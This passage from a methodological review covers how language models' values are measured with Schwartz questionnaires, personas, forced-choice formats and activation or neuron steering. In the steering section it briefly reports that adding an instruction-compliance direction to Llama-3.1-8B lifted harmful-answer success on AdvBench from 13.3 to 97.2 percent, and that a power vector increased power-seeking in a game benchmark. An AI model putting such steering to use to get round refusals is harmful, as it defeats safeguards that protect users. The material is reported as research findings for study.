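For job role, the models almost always reproduced the direction of the human difference, and on average they reproduced its size. This is the best evidence in the audit that a persona can bring out real differences between people. However, the effect of job role ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 across models. The comparison for education is weak because only 15 employees had secondary education.

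Models match a difference between groups much more easily than they match one person's answers, as their responses to "I don't like changes" illustrate. Thirty employees had rated this item, and 31 models answered it 20 times for each employee. A model's average answer for an employee correlated at only .05 with the employee's own answer. It correlated at −.72 with one field of the profile, the employee's rating of how relevant recent changes were to them personally. Among all 263 real employees, their own answers correlated with that rating at −.14.

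The models applied a weak tendency almost as a rule, answering as if people for whom the changes are irrelevant must dislike change. One employee had rated the relevance of the changes 9 out of 10 but disliked change more than anyone else in the group, answering 4 on the five-point scale. Gemini 3 Flash answered 2 for this person in 19 of 20 runs. Another employee had rated the relevance 2 out of 10 and answered 3, but the model answered 4 or 5 in every run.

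Compression and caricature can occur together. For most models, the simulated employees' answers to this item varied less than the real employees' answers did, but the remaining variation depended heavily on one field. The spread of the answers alone does not reveal this caricature. The average can also mislead, since GPT-5.4-mini came close to the human mean by answering 2 in 552 of 560 runs.

The facts included in a persona also matter. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, had nine models complete mental health questionnaires as randomly generated people, described by demographics and personality traits. Demographics alone explained no meaningful share of the differences in depression, anxiety or stress scores. Neuroticism, a personality trait closely related to these conditions, was among the strongest predictors of depression and anxiety.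 The study had no human answers to the same questionnaires, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerated the link. But the result suggests that naming a trait close to what the questionnaire measures will change the scores much more than giving an age and an occupation.

### Demographic personas on the Schwartz questionnaires

Song and colleagues gave seven open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen and GPT-OSS families eight personas, each defined by one attribute, such as being a woman, over 80 or right-wing. The models completed the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 value questionnaires, and the researchers compared how each persona changed the models' ten value scores with how the corresponding group differs in the European Social Survey.

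They also looked for the same changes in the models' answers to ordinary users. They used 104 real queries, each with five prewritten answers. Earlier research had linked these answers to particular values through the judgments of 681 people. A model's score for a value depends on the probability it assigns to the answers linked to that value.

The table shows the cosine similarity between the models' changes and the human differences. The similarity is 1 if the two patterns point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

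| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Answers to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | .68 | .42 | −.59 |
| Female | .06 | .13 | .62 |
| Aged 20–39 | .95 | .60 | −.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | .89 | .82 | .05 |
| Right-wing | .70 | .69 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | .86 | .78 | .65 |
| Below university education | .53 | .71 | −.40 |
| University education or higher | .10 | −.42 | .35 |
| Average | .60 | .47 | −.03 |

The questionnaire scores mostly changed in the direction expected from the survey. On the PVQ-40, 62 of the 80 changes were in that direction. For the answers to users, 40 of 80 were, which is no better than chance.

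Song and colleagues describe the changes in the answers to users as incoherent. The signs in the last column suggest something more specific. Men and women together make up nearly the whole survey sample, so if men sit above the overall average on a value, women sit below it. Their two patterns of difference are therefore almost exact opposites. The male persona scored −.59 against the male pattern and the female persona +.62 against the female one, which means that both moved the model in the female direction. Likewise, both education personas moved it toward the university-educated pattern, and both political personas toward the left-wing one. (The last case is less clear-cut because many people are in the political centre.)

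Adding any persona seems to change the probabilities in a similar way, and this shared change seems to outweigh the effect specific to each persona. The questionnaire scores show a slight sign of this too, since both education personas moved the PVQ-21 scores toward the pattern of people without a degree. That would be an effect of role-play, but centering wouldn't remove it, because the shift raises some values relative to others. A study that steers a model with a persona could include a neutral persona as a control to measure the shared change.

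The questionnaire scores also moved too far. The average change, divided by the spread of the ten values in the starting profile, was 0.67 on the PVQ-40 and 0.71 on the PVQ-21, compared with 0.20 for the human groups. This is consistent with caricature, since the models' version of a person over 80 differs from the population much more than the average person over 80 does. Part of the gap could come from dividing by the spread, which inflates the change for a model whose starting profile is flat.

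These changes are relatively larger than those in the Lithuanian audit, where changing a job role moved answers by about as much as it does among people. This may be because a persona with a single attribute gives the model no other information to use, while each fact in an eleven-fact profile has less influence. The two studies used different questionnaires and units, so this is only a hypothesis.

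### Recognising what an item measures

Personas change how models answer the questionnaire but not how they answer users, possibly in part because only the questionnaire items reveal what they measure. Song and colleagues asked models whether a given item measures a given value or trait. On an accuracy score with a maximum of 1, the models averaged between .69 and .83 on the four questionnaires and .09 on the answers to users. To answer as an old person, a model that identifies a portrait as being about tradition only has to apply the stereotype that old people are traditional.

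The researchers' rewritten items test this explanation. In the personality inventory, for example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and consistency fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, the share of the variance explained by which value an item measures fell from .526 to .432, but it fell in only five of the eight models and the drop could be due to chance (p = .078). Rewriting made the values only slightly harder for the models to recognise, with accuracy falling from .70 to .63. The explanation is plausible for value portraits, but the evidence is stronger for personality items. The researchers did not repeat the persona experiment with the rewritten items, which would have been the most direct test.

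The prewritten answers to users are also an imperfect measure of behaviour. The models did not write them, and a persona can make an answer less probable because of the answer's tone or vocabulary rather than the values it expresses. But in a separate check, people's PVQ-21 scores predicted which answers they would identify with, so the answers do carry information about values.

### Does a persona raise the mean rating?

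None of these studies isolates the effect of a persona on the mean rating of Schwartz items, so we can't tell from them whether ratings rise, fall or spread out. They also don't vary only the warmth of a description. Some of their results do narrow the possibilities.

In the Lithuanian audit, the models' raw average answer was 0.49 points below the employees', but the models might have answered just as low without a profile. The decision models allow a better comparison, because the researchers also ran them with an empty profile. Adding the profile changed the average rating of an item by 4 to 18 percent of the length of the scale, depending on the model, counting rises and falls alike.

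The persona experiment limits how large a uniform rise could be. Split the change in the ten value scores into a part that is the same for all ten, u, and a remainder with typical size p (its root mean square). If the human differences sum to zero, as they do with centered scores, then:

cosine similarity ≤ p / √(p² + u²)

For the persona aged 20–39, the similarity on the PVQ-40 is .95, so a uniform rise can be at most about a third as large as all the other changes together. For the right-wing persona, the similarity is .70, and a uniform rise could be as large as the other changes together. These limits don't hold if the human differences also include a uniform part. They apply to the models as a group, so a rise in one model could cancel a fall in another.

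The evidence on profile detail covers only overall similarity to the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the models progressively longer profiles. Compared with no profile, the full profile raised their similarity score, which has a maximum of 1, by 0.18 on average. Adding a description of the changes at work made almost no further difference, and rewriting the profile as a paragraph changed the score by 0.05 in the median model. These results don't show whether detail raises or lowers the mean rating, since a better match to people could come with either.

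A favourable description could also raise all the ratings through a halo effect. A single dimension accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the simulated employees' answers for the median text-generating model, compared with 28 percent among all the real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model reads a profile as "hardworking" or "conscientious" and then answers everything to match. Reverse-keyed items make this easy to tell apart from acquiescence, because a halo effect leads the model to reject "I don't like changes". Value portraits, except perhaps those of power, describe something a person might be proud of, so the same effect could raise all their ratings and look exactly like acquiescence.

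To test this directly, researchers could give the same models the PVQ-RR with no persona, a neutral persona, a warm one and a detailed one, and report the mean rating, the standard deviation and the number of answers at each scale point. If the mean rises equally with all three personas, role-play is the likely cause. If it rises only with the warm one, a halo effect is more likely. Adding reverse-keyed statements about the same person would distinguish a halo effect from agreement bias. Rozen and colleagues already have part of the data from their PVQ-RR runs with and without an added identity.

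## Experiments that replace ratings with choices, rankings and sorts

A model can rate every value portrait 5, but it can't choose both portraits in a pair. In 2026 several research teams therefore replaced ratings with choices, rankings and sorting tasks. These formats stop a model from agreeing with everything, but they also make its answers depend more on the position of each option, and they don't easily show how strongly it endorses values overall.

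### What a choice removes and what it adds

*A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) describes three common kinds of forced-choice task: picking the statement that fits best, ranking all the statements in a small block, and marking the statements that fit most and least.

Asking respondents to compare statements removes the effect of a habit of agreeing, because a shift that applies equally to every statement cancels in the comparison. Centering also cancels the shift, but only after the ratings have been given, so it can't recover differences lost at the top of the scale. In the earlier example, adding two points to every rating left benevolence and security tied at 6, but the same respondent would still pick benevolence if they had to choose between the two.

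In a forced choice, a respondent who holds two values equally must still pick one, so the pick depends on something else, such as the order, length or wording of the options. A model that always gives its most probable answer will make the same pick every time, so a near tie can look like a firm preference. Some formats avoid this by offering "about the same" as an answer.

Counting choices also produces ipsative scores. If a respondent chooses once between each pair of ten values, the ten scores always sum to 45.

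### Position bias that looks like neutrality

Researchers usually correct for position bias by asking each question twice, with the options swapped, and averaging the results. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows how this can mislead. The table gives invented results for four models choosing between safety and freedom.

| Model | Picks safety when it is option A | Picks safety when it is option B | Average |
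|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Prefers safety | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Prefers safety and leans toward A | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Averaging works well for the last model, whose preference still shows despite its slight lean toward A. It fails for the model that always answers A, which appears perfectly balanced even though its answers contain no information about whether it prefers safety or freedom.

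Won and colleagues tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, mostly in Korean, asking each question 20 times in each order. They called a model "position-locked" on a dilemma if its most frequent answer was the same letter in both orders. They also computed a common index of how strongly a model commits to its choices:

concentration = average over dilemmas of 2 × |share choosing one side − 0.5|

The index is 1 if a model always picks the same side of each dilemma and 0 if every choice splits evenly. The three models with the lowest scores were also the three most often locked. Across all nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −.986. This correlation is partly built in, because a locked dilemma by definition adds almost nothing to the index.

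The stronger evidence comes from retesting the three models under other conditions. The researchers had first queried the two Claude models through Anthropic's command-line client and DeepSeek through an agent program that restricted its reasoning. They next queried the models directly through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs), and then switched reasoning on.

| | Locked dilemmas: original client / API / API with reasoning | Concentration: original client / API / API with reasoning |
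|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% / 39% / 22% | .34 / .66 / .64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% / 28% / 17% | .48 / .79 / .67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% / no result / 22% | .06 / no result / .63 |

DeepSeek appeared to have almost no value preferences in its original setting but showed clear ones with reasoning on. The low figures did not measure values at all, though Won and colleagues stress that the higher ones aren't necessarily the models' true values.

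An indifferent model also looks locked on some dilemmas by chance. With 20 answers per order, the probability of an exact tie is .176, and a tie doesn't count as locked, so the expected share of locked dilemmas is (1 − .176)²/2, or about 34 percent. Sonnet's share of 50 percent (9 of 18 dilemmas) is not reliably above that, so only Opus and DeepSeek clearly show a lock. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked dilemmas next to every measure of commitment and comparing it with this chance level.

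Leaving the order fixed is even riskier. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured 20 models on two cultural dimensions, sacred against secular values and obedience against emancipation, using 224 two-option scenarios. A model's score is the share of its answers at one designated pole. A word-based check could identify the option at that pole in 141 items (including one duplicate), and it was the second option in 129 of them. If a model favoured second options by 10 percentage points regardless of their content, its score on those 141 items would rise by 10 × (129 − 12)/141, or about 8 percentage points.

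Didenko and colleagues found that the ranking of the models was fairly stable across topics, decision roles, languages and temperatures. But the options were always in the same order, so a constant preference for one position would also have produced a stable ranking. A pilot study had found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the number of items and the size of the effect. Researchers can swap the options without adding runs by using the reversed order in half of their repeated runs. Didenko and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this gave slightly better results than the same number of runs in one order.

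### Thurstonian scoring, step by step

Besides counting choices, researchers can fit Thurstonian item response models, which estimate the strength of the preferences behind the choices. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) uses a version for graded pairs, in which the respondent says which of two statements fits better and by how much. The seven-point scale runs from 1 (the left statement fits much better) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right statement fits much better).

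1. Each respondent has an unknown position θ on every trait or value.
2. Each statement has a latent utility, a hidden measure of how well it fits the respondent. This is μ = a × θ, where a expresses how strongly the statement reflects the trait. For a reverse-keyed statement, a is negative.
3. The comparison depends on the difference between the two utilities: η = (μ right − μ left)/√2. Dividing by √2 keeps η on a similar scale to a single utility.
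4. Six thresholds, κ₁ to κ₆, divide the range of η into the seven possible answers. The probability of an answer of k or higher is 1/(1 + e^−(η − κₖ₋₁)).
5. A computer program works backwards from everyone's answers to the values of θ, a and κ that best explain them.

Suppose a respondent is at 0.2 on achievement and 1.0 on benevolence. The left statement is about achievement (a = 1) and the right one is about benevolence (a = 1.5). The statements' utilities are 0.2 and 1.5, so η = 1.3/√2 = 0.92. If the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the probability is .60 that the respondent favours the benevolence statement, .20 that they answer "about the same", and .20 that they favour the achievement statement. The most likely answer is 5, "slightly more accurate" for the right statement.

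Unlike a count of which statement was preferred in each pair, the statistical model also uses the strength of the preference and gives more weight to statements that reflect their trait well. All respondents share the same a and κ for a given pair. The program sets the scale of θ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of +1 on benevolence is one standard deviation above the average respondent. A respondent's scores need not add up to a constant.

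That makes scores comparable between respondents in principle, but only if the answers contain information about each respondent's overall level. The next table compares a respondent at 0 on two values with one at +1 on both.

| Statements in the pair | η for the respondent at 0 | η for the respondent at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary, a = 1 for each | 0 | 0 |
| Both ordinary, a = 1 on the left and 2 on the right | 0 | 0.71 |
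| Ordinary on the left (a = 1), reverse-keyed on the right (a = −1) | 0 | −1.41 |

When two ordinary statements reflect their values equally well, the two respondents give the same answers, and no statistical model can distinguish the respondents. Using statements that reflect their values unequally well helps a little. Pairing an ordinary statement with a reverse-keyed one helps much more, because η then depends on the sum of the two positions instead of their difference.

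The Schwartz questionnaires contain no reverse-keyed portraits, so Thurstonian scoring of paired portraits should recover a model's relative priorities well but give a poor estimate of its overall commitment to values. It would not show whether a high mean rating comes from a response style or a real commitment.

### Pairs matched for desirability

A model can still give socially desirable answers in a choice format if one option is more flattering than the other. For example, it may choose helping friends over being in charge because helping friends makes a better impression. Okada and colleagues tried to remove this cue by pairing statements that are equally flattering.

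They started from 98 statements in a Big Five personality inventory and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each one's desirability from 1 to 9. In a separate check on 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings. An optimisation program then formed 30 pairs, each with statements about two different traits. The ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 on average and by 0.18 at most. For example, the program paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure" (both rated 9.00), and "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02).

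Nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered as 50 invented people whose personalities the researchers had specified in advance. Each model answered the 60 statements both as single ratings and as 30 graded pairs. It did so once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. For each model and trait, the researchers measured the effect of the second instruction as:

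effect size = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes across the 50 people

A positive effect means a change in the desirable direction.

| | Ratings | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model and trait combinations with a significant change | 45 of 45 | 4 of 45 |
| Typical effect size for a model | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Recovery of the specified personalities | Often higher | Mostly .50 or higher |

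All 45 rating effects were significant at the 1 percent level after a correction for multiple tests. With 50 people, that requires an effect of roughly 0.55 or more, so none was small. Okada and colleagues describe them as comparable to the effects of asking people to fake a personality test. The matched pairs reduced the effect for every model, though some models still changed noticeably.

Recovery is the correlation between the estimated traits and the specified ones when the model answers honestly. Measuring it guards against mistaking uninformative answers for resistance to faking, since a model that answered "about the same" to every pair would show no faking but would also recover nothing. The researchers note that the comparison of recovery is slightly unfair to the matched pairs, because 60 ratings provide twice as many answers as 30 comparisons. Fewer answers could also make the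 faking effect look smaller, because noisier scores increase the standard deviation that the effect is divided by.

In all 30 matched pairs, either both statements point toward the desirable end of their traits or both point away from it (for neuroticism, the desirable end is the low one). If a model makes a person look better by the same amount on all five traits, the two utilities in a pair change together, and the answer barely changes unless one statement reflects its trait more strongly. Part of the reduction may therefore occur because the format can't detect a general improvement, just as centering can't detect a general rise in ratings.

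Recovery figures between .50 and .70 could come from a test that measures only relative standing. The researchers gave the invented people realistic correlations between traits, which average .31 if all five traits are scored in the desirable direction. The variance of a person's average across the five traits is therefore (1 + 4 × .31)/5 = .45, by the formula used earlier for the variance of v̄. Scores that contained no information about this average, but were otherwise perfect, would still correlate with the specified traits at about √(1 − .45) = .74.

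With value questionnaires, too, it is probably harder to make a good impression when both options are equally attractive, but such pairs would be more difficult to build. Every personality trait in the inventory has flattering and unflattering statements, but a value portrait always describes someone who holds the value. If people find nearly all benevolence portraits more attractive than nearly all power portraits, few matched pairs can contain one of each, although the conflict between these two values is one of the central ones in Schwartz's theory. Desirability also varies between cultures, so Okada and colleagues advise measuring it again for each new population.

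### Ratings and choices on the same content

If ratings and choices measure the same preferences, a model should usually choose the response it rated higher. *STONIC* tested this on 5,144 situations from four existing collections, with 35 model configurations (20 instruction-tuned and 15 base). Each model rated every response separately, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It then chose between pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders.

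Eighteen of the 35 configurations didn't give enough usable answers. The other 17 all tended to choose the responses they had rated higher, in each of the four collections. *STONIC* counts ten of these as supported because they also met its requirements for complete data and statistical significance. The remaining seven showed the same tendency but didn't meet both requirements.

For the ten supported configurations, the median rate of agreement between ratings and choices was 73 percent, where chance is 50. The highest was 86 percent, for Qwen3.6-27B. These figures count a pair with tied ratings as half an agreement, which lowers them:

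agreement on untied pairs = 50% + (overall agreement − 50%) / share of untied pairs

If 30 percent of the pairs had been tied, for example, 73 percent overall would mean about 83 percent agreement on the rest.

Agreement was lowest, at a median of 62 percent, on 104 long social situations that offer five responses each. In one of these, about a divorce, GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. Separate ratings evidently don't always predict which of two attractive options a model will pick.

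*STONIC* also used an automated scorer to translate the responses into Schwartz's ten values. The value rankings from ratings and choices had a median correlation of .73 across 17 configurations. The correlation between ratings and freely written answers was lower, at .43. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, while self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the choices. These comparisons suggest that ratings and choices give similar but not interchangeable value profiles, though *STONIC* treats them as exploratory because the scorer detected values in too few of the texts. Option order also affected the choices in all 18 configurations eligible for the order test, so a comparison based on a single order could have found a different level of agreement.

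Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, compared the formats on a different subject, how people manage their emotions in front of others. GPT-5.4 played 50 fictional characters in 500 scenarios. In one version, it chose one of three reactions: faking an emotion, working to change the feeling, or showing the feeling openly. In the other, it rated from 1 to 5 how likely the character was to react in each way. The table shows how the characters' traits correlated with the choices and with the ratings.

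| Trait | Faking: choice / rating | Changing the feeling: choice / rating | Showing it openly: choice / rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −.45 / −.28 | .60 / .63 | −.57 / −.52 |
| Emotional stability | −.35 / −.37 | .52 / .50 | −.52 / −.50 |
| Agreeableness | −.28 / .12 | .14 / .24 | −.07 / .19 |

The two formats agree well for conscientiousness and emotional stability. This agreement matters because the three shares of choices must add up to 100 percent, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. The ratings don't have this constraint, and they confirm that conscientious characters became less likely to show their feelings openly.

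The two formats differ on agreeableness. Its three correlations with the ratings are all positive, as they would be if GPT-5.4 gave slightly higher numbers to every reaction when playing an agreeable character, but two of its three correlations with the choices are negative. None of the six is statistically significant, so this is only a hint of rating inflation. The overall match between formats is good evidence that strong associations hold when the format changes, though it comes from one model and doesn't involve Schwartz's values.

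Earlier comparisons also disagree with each other. Didenko and colleagues cite one in which models' survey answers became close to random after the researchers adjusted for the order and labels of the options, and another in which multiple-choice and open-ended answers were relatively consistent.

### Sorting 140 statements

In a Q-sort, the respondent arranges a large set of statements in columns from lowest to highest priority, and each column holds a fixed number of statements. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 140 moral statements based mainly on Schwartz's 19 values. Their sort has nine columns, scored from −4 to +4, which hold 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

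Every completed sort therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.14. This removes acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding, much like centering a respondent's ratings and dividing them by their standard deviation. It has the same drawback, since someone who barely distinguishes between the statements must still put eight of them at the top and eight at the bottom.

Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements by hand. Twelve models ranked all 140 statements in a single answer, and a program assigned the ranks to columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in total.

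The models differed greatly in consistency. Two Qwen3 models produced exactly the same sort every time, while GPT-5.1's sorts correlated with each other at only .47 at temperature zero. Perfect repetition doesn't show that a model compared the statements, because a model that simply copied them in the order given would also repeat itself exactly if that order never changed.

The people's sorts fell into three shared viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues named "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". They compared each model's average sort with all three and kept the best match. The median correlation was .14 and the highest was .33, so no model came close to a typical human order of priorities. The low correlations may reflect the difficulty of the task as much as the models' values. People could move statements around while sorting, but the models had to rank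 all 140 in a single answer, which is hard. A rating version of the same statements would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording by paraphrasing the instructions for GPT-5.1 and comparing the average sorts. Given how much GPT-5.1's individual sorts vary, two averages of three sorts each should correlate at about .73 if the wording made no difference. The actual correlations were .10 at temperature zero and .30 at the higher temperature. Fixing the distribution of the answers evidently did not make the order of priorities robust to rewording.

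### Best-worst surveys of models

Best-worst scaling would be an easier task because the respondent sees only a few values at a time. Such surveys have worked well with people, but researchers seem to have rarely or never used them to measure language models' own values.

Researchers have used the format with models for a different purpose, labelling texts. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 picked the best and worst examples from sets of four texts. Each answer settles five of the six comparisons in a set, all but the one between the two middle texts. The two models agreed with each other more than with the human annotators, and picking the worst text seemed easier than picking the best. This shows that models can follow the format, but not that their choices among values would be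 stable.

A best-worst value survey for models would need to show each value in every position equally often and report how often the model picked each position. Giving the same model the PVQ-RR would show whether its best-worst scores match its centered ratings.

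## Steering experiments: how the scoring rule changes the measured effect

Researchers steer a model through a prompt, through further training, or by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. To see whether steering worked, they score the model's questionnaire answers before and after. Some studies report how much the target value rose, others how much it rose relative to the model's other values, and others how closely the whole profile of values matches a target profile. The same answers can therefore show success on one measure and failure on another.

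### From a raw change to a centered change

Centering subtracts the respondent's mean rating both before and after steering. If all values have the same number of items, it follows that:

centered change = raw change − average raw change over all values

Suppose the target value rises by T points and the other k − 1 values rise by o points on average. Then:

centered gain of the target = (T − o) × (k − 1) / k

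average centered change of the others = −(T − o) / k

With ten values, the centered gain is nine tenths of the difference between the target's rise and the average rise of the rest.

The invented respondent from earlier rates benevolence and universalism 5 and power 2, with a mean rating of 3.7. A researcher wants to raise power to 5 and leave the other values unchanged. One attempt raises power by 3 points and each of the other nine values by 0.5. The mean rating rises by (3 + 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.75, so power has a raw gain of 3 and a centered gain of 2.25. The centered score of each other value falls by 0.25, although its raw rating rose. Another attempt raises all ten values by 1 point, which gives power a raw gain of 1 and a centered gain of 0.

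| Measure | Before | Power +3, others +0.5 | Everything +1 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score for power | 2 | 5 | 3 | Does the model rate power higher? |
| Centered score for power | −1.7 | +0.55 | −1.7 | Did power gain on the other values? |
| Rank of power | 10th | Tied for 3rd | 10th | How many values did power overtake? |
| Correlation with the target profile | .43 | .98 | .43 | Do the relative priorities match the target? |
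| Average absolute distance to the target | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.10 | How many points off is a typical value? |
| Root mean square distance to the target | 0.95 | 0.47 | 1.14 | The same, with large errors counting for more |

The second attempt looks like a modest success on the raw score. The centered score, the rank and the correlation don't change, because raising every value equally leaves the priorities as they were. Only the two distances show that the attempt made things worse, because it moved nine values that were already correct.

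After the first attempt, power is exactly on target, but the other nine values are each half a point too high. The average absolute distance rises because these errors add up to 4.5 points, more than the single 3-point error they replaced. The root mean square distance falls because squaring each error before averaging makes one error of 3 points count for more than nine errors of half a point. A study that reports only "distance to the target" therefore needs to specify which distance it used.

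Ranks are a coarse measure. If power rose from 2 to 2.9, it would still rank last, because stimulation and tradition are at 3. If it rose another 0.7, to 3.6, it would pass five values.

The best measure depends on what the steering is for. A model that has to reproduce a person's questionnaire answers should match them closely in absolute terms. For a model that gives advice, the order of priority among values probably matters more, since advice usually involves choosing one value over another.

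### Naming one value moves its neighbours too

Rozen and colleagues provide an early example of steering with centered scores. In one of their identity prompts, the "value anchor", they ask the model to answer the PVQ-RR as a person who emphasises one value. They took the anchors' wording from the best-worst survey by Lee, Sneddon, Schwartz and colleagues so that the anchors would not simply repeat the questionnaire items they were meant to affect. The anchor for stimulation, for example, was "having an exciting life; having all sorts of new experiences".

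They tested six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model answered 300 times per prompt at each of two temperatures. They used the correlations among the 19 values across the 300 runs to draw a map of the values, aligned it with the human map, and summed the squared differences between the positions. The table shows the range of this misfit across models and temperatures.

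| Prompt | Misfit to the human circle |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no identity | .42–.92 |
| Value anchor | .10–.23 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | .15–.75 |
| Character sketch | .22–.58 |
| Title and surname | .12–.71 |

The value anchor fit best or tied for best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. Runs without an identity differ mainly by chance, so the poor fit of the basic prompt doesn't mean that the models' priorities contradict Schwartz's theory.

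To find out why anchoring produced the circle, Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores from all 19 anchors by distance from the anchored value. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored almost as high, and scores fell steadily toward the opposite side of the circle. The curve resembled a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

Centering can't have produced this shape, because it subtracts the same number from all 19 scores in a run, which shifts the curve without changing its shape. If the models had raised only the anchored value, the other 18 would have formed a flat line. Differences in how popular the values are can't explain the shape either, because every value appears once at every distance. The models' answers evidently reflect what else a person with the anchored value would care about. This may come from the meanings of the words, since someone who wants an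 exciting life will plausibly also want a good time. The curve therefore doesn't show that the models weigh the values against each other when they act.

The published averages are all centered, which hides how the models used the scale. When prompted with a title and surname, GPT-4 at temperature zero had the same centered average, 0.66, on six of the 19 values. It probably gave nearly all 18 items for these values the same rating. If that rating was a 6, the model's mean rating was 5.34 and the six values were already at the top of the scale. If it was a 5, the mean rating was 4.34 and the six values could still have been rated higher. The raw scores would show which rating the model gave.

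### Raw gains on the target value

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, steered models by changing their activations. They collected responses to 26,334 real user queries and had GPT-4o-mini sort them by whether they expressed a given value. They then computed a "value vector" and added it to the model's activations at one layer, for every token:

value vector = average activation when the value is expressed − average activation when it is not

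steered activation = original activation + α × value vector

The number α sets the steering strength. Each value has two vectors. The "intrinsic" vector comes from ordinary responses, and the "prompted" one comes from responses the model wrote when instructed to prioritise the value.

Han and colleagues steered each of the ten values in turn and measured success by the average raw change in the target value's PVQ score. For Qwen2.5-7B in English, this was +1.86 with the intrinsic vectors and +2.44 with the prompted ones. The tables give only the target value's change, but calculating a centered gain also requires the changes in the other nine values.

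The published figures give a rough range for the centered gain. In a related test at slightly higher strength, the prompted vectors raised the average target score by 2.84 points, from 2.92 to 5.76. The starting score is averaged over all ten values, so 2.92 is also the unsteered model's mean rating, with each value weighted equally. If the other nine values did not change, the centered gain was 0.9 × 2.84 = 2.56. If they all rose as much as the target, it was zero, and if they fell, it was more than 2.56.

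Han and colleagues also found that values with higher initial scores gained less. The correlation between initial score and gain was −.66 for intrinsic vectors and −.74 for prompted vectors. They attribute this pattern to the ceiling of the scale, which is a sensible explanation, but rating inflation would also produce it. If steering made a model answer 6 to every portrait, each target value's gain would be 6 minus its initial score, and the correlation would be exactly −1.

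Another of their findings gives a specific reason to suspect inflation. For each of the ten values, they subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The differences pointed in a similar direction, with an average cosine similarity of .476. They interpret this shared direction as compliance with instructions. When they added it to Llama-3.1-8B along with prompts that encourage compliance, attempts to elicit harmful answers on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 97.2 percent of the time, up from 13.3 percent.

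A direction shared by all the prompted vectors would affect the model in a similar way whichever value the researcher chose. If it made the model more likely to answer "very much like me", it would inflate the raw gain for every target value. Researchers could test this by adding only the shared direction and scoring all ten values.

There is also good evidence that the vectors carry something specific to each value. Han and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores a model's choices. The prompted power vector increased power-seeking by 11.3 percent and ethical violations by 12.3 percent, while the prompted benevolence vector reduced them by 3.1 and 7.5 percent. A general readiness to endorse everything wouldn't explain why the two vectors had opposite effects. It is still uncertain how much of the gain on the questionnaire is specific to the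 target value.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, changed individual neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer. They had models answer questions under descriptions of a value and of its opposite, and compared how often each neuron was active:

difference = share of prompts that activate the neuron under the value − share under its opposite

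The researchers classified neurons with a difference of at least 3 percentage points as supporting the value, and those with a difference of −3 or below as opposing it. To steer toward the value, they amplified the supporting neurons and suppressed the opposing ones. They did the reverse to steer away from it.

The scores in their table labelled "PVQ40" come from an AI judge, not from the model's own ratings. The judge read the steered model's written answers and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they reflected the target. Any bias in these scores therefore comes from how the judge uses the scale or from the style of the answers, not from the model's habits in filling in questionnaires.

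For Llama-3.1-8B, scores on the four broad groups of values were 2.10 to 2.72 points higher after steering toward the group than after steering away from it, which is a large effect on a scale that spans four points. The table again shows only the target group's score for each steered model. Averaging the four scores wouldn't give a mean rating to subtract, because each comes from a differently edited model.

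As a control, Su and colleagues edited the same number of randomly chosen neurons. This barely changed the scores, so editing alone doesn't raise them. Editing the selected neurons could still make answers more emphatic about values of all kinds, but the selection method makes this less likely. A neuron that responds to any talk of values would be active under both the value and its opposite, so the difference in its activity would be close to zero. Scoring all four groups after each edit would show how specific the effect is.

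### One steered model in several formats

Han and colleagues also scored the same steered models in several formats, which shows how much the result depends on the format. Besides using the usual questionnaire, they had models respond to the PVQ-40 portraits in their own words, and GPT-4o scored these answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the changes on the target value for some combinations.

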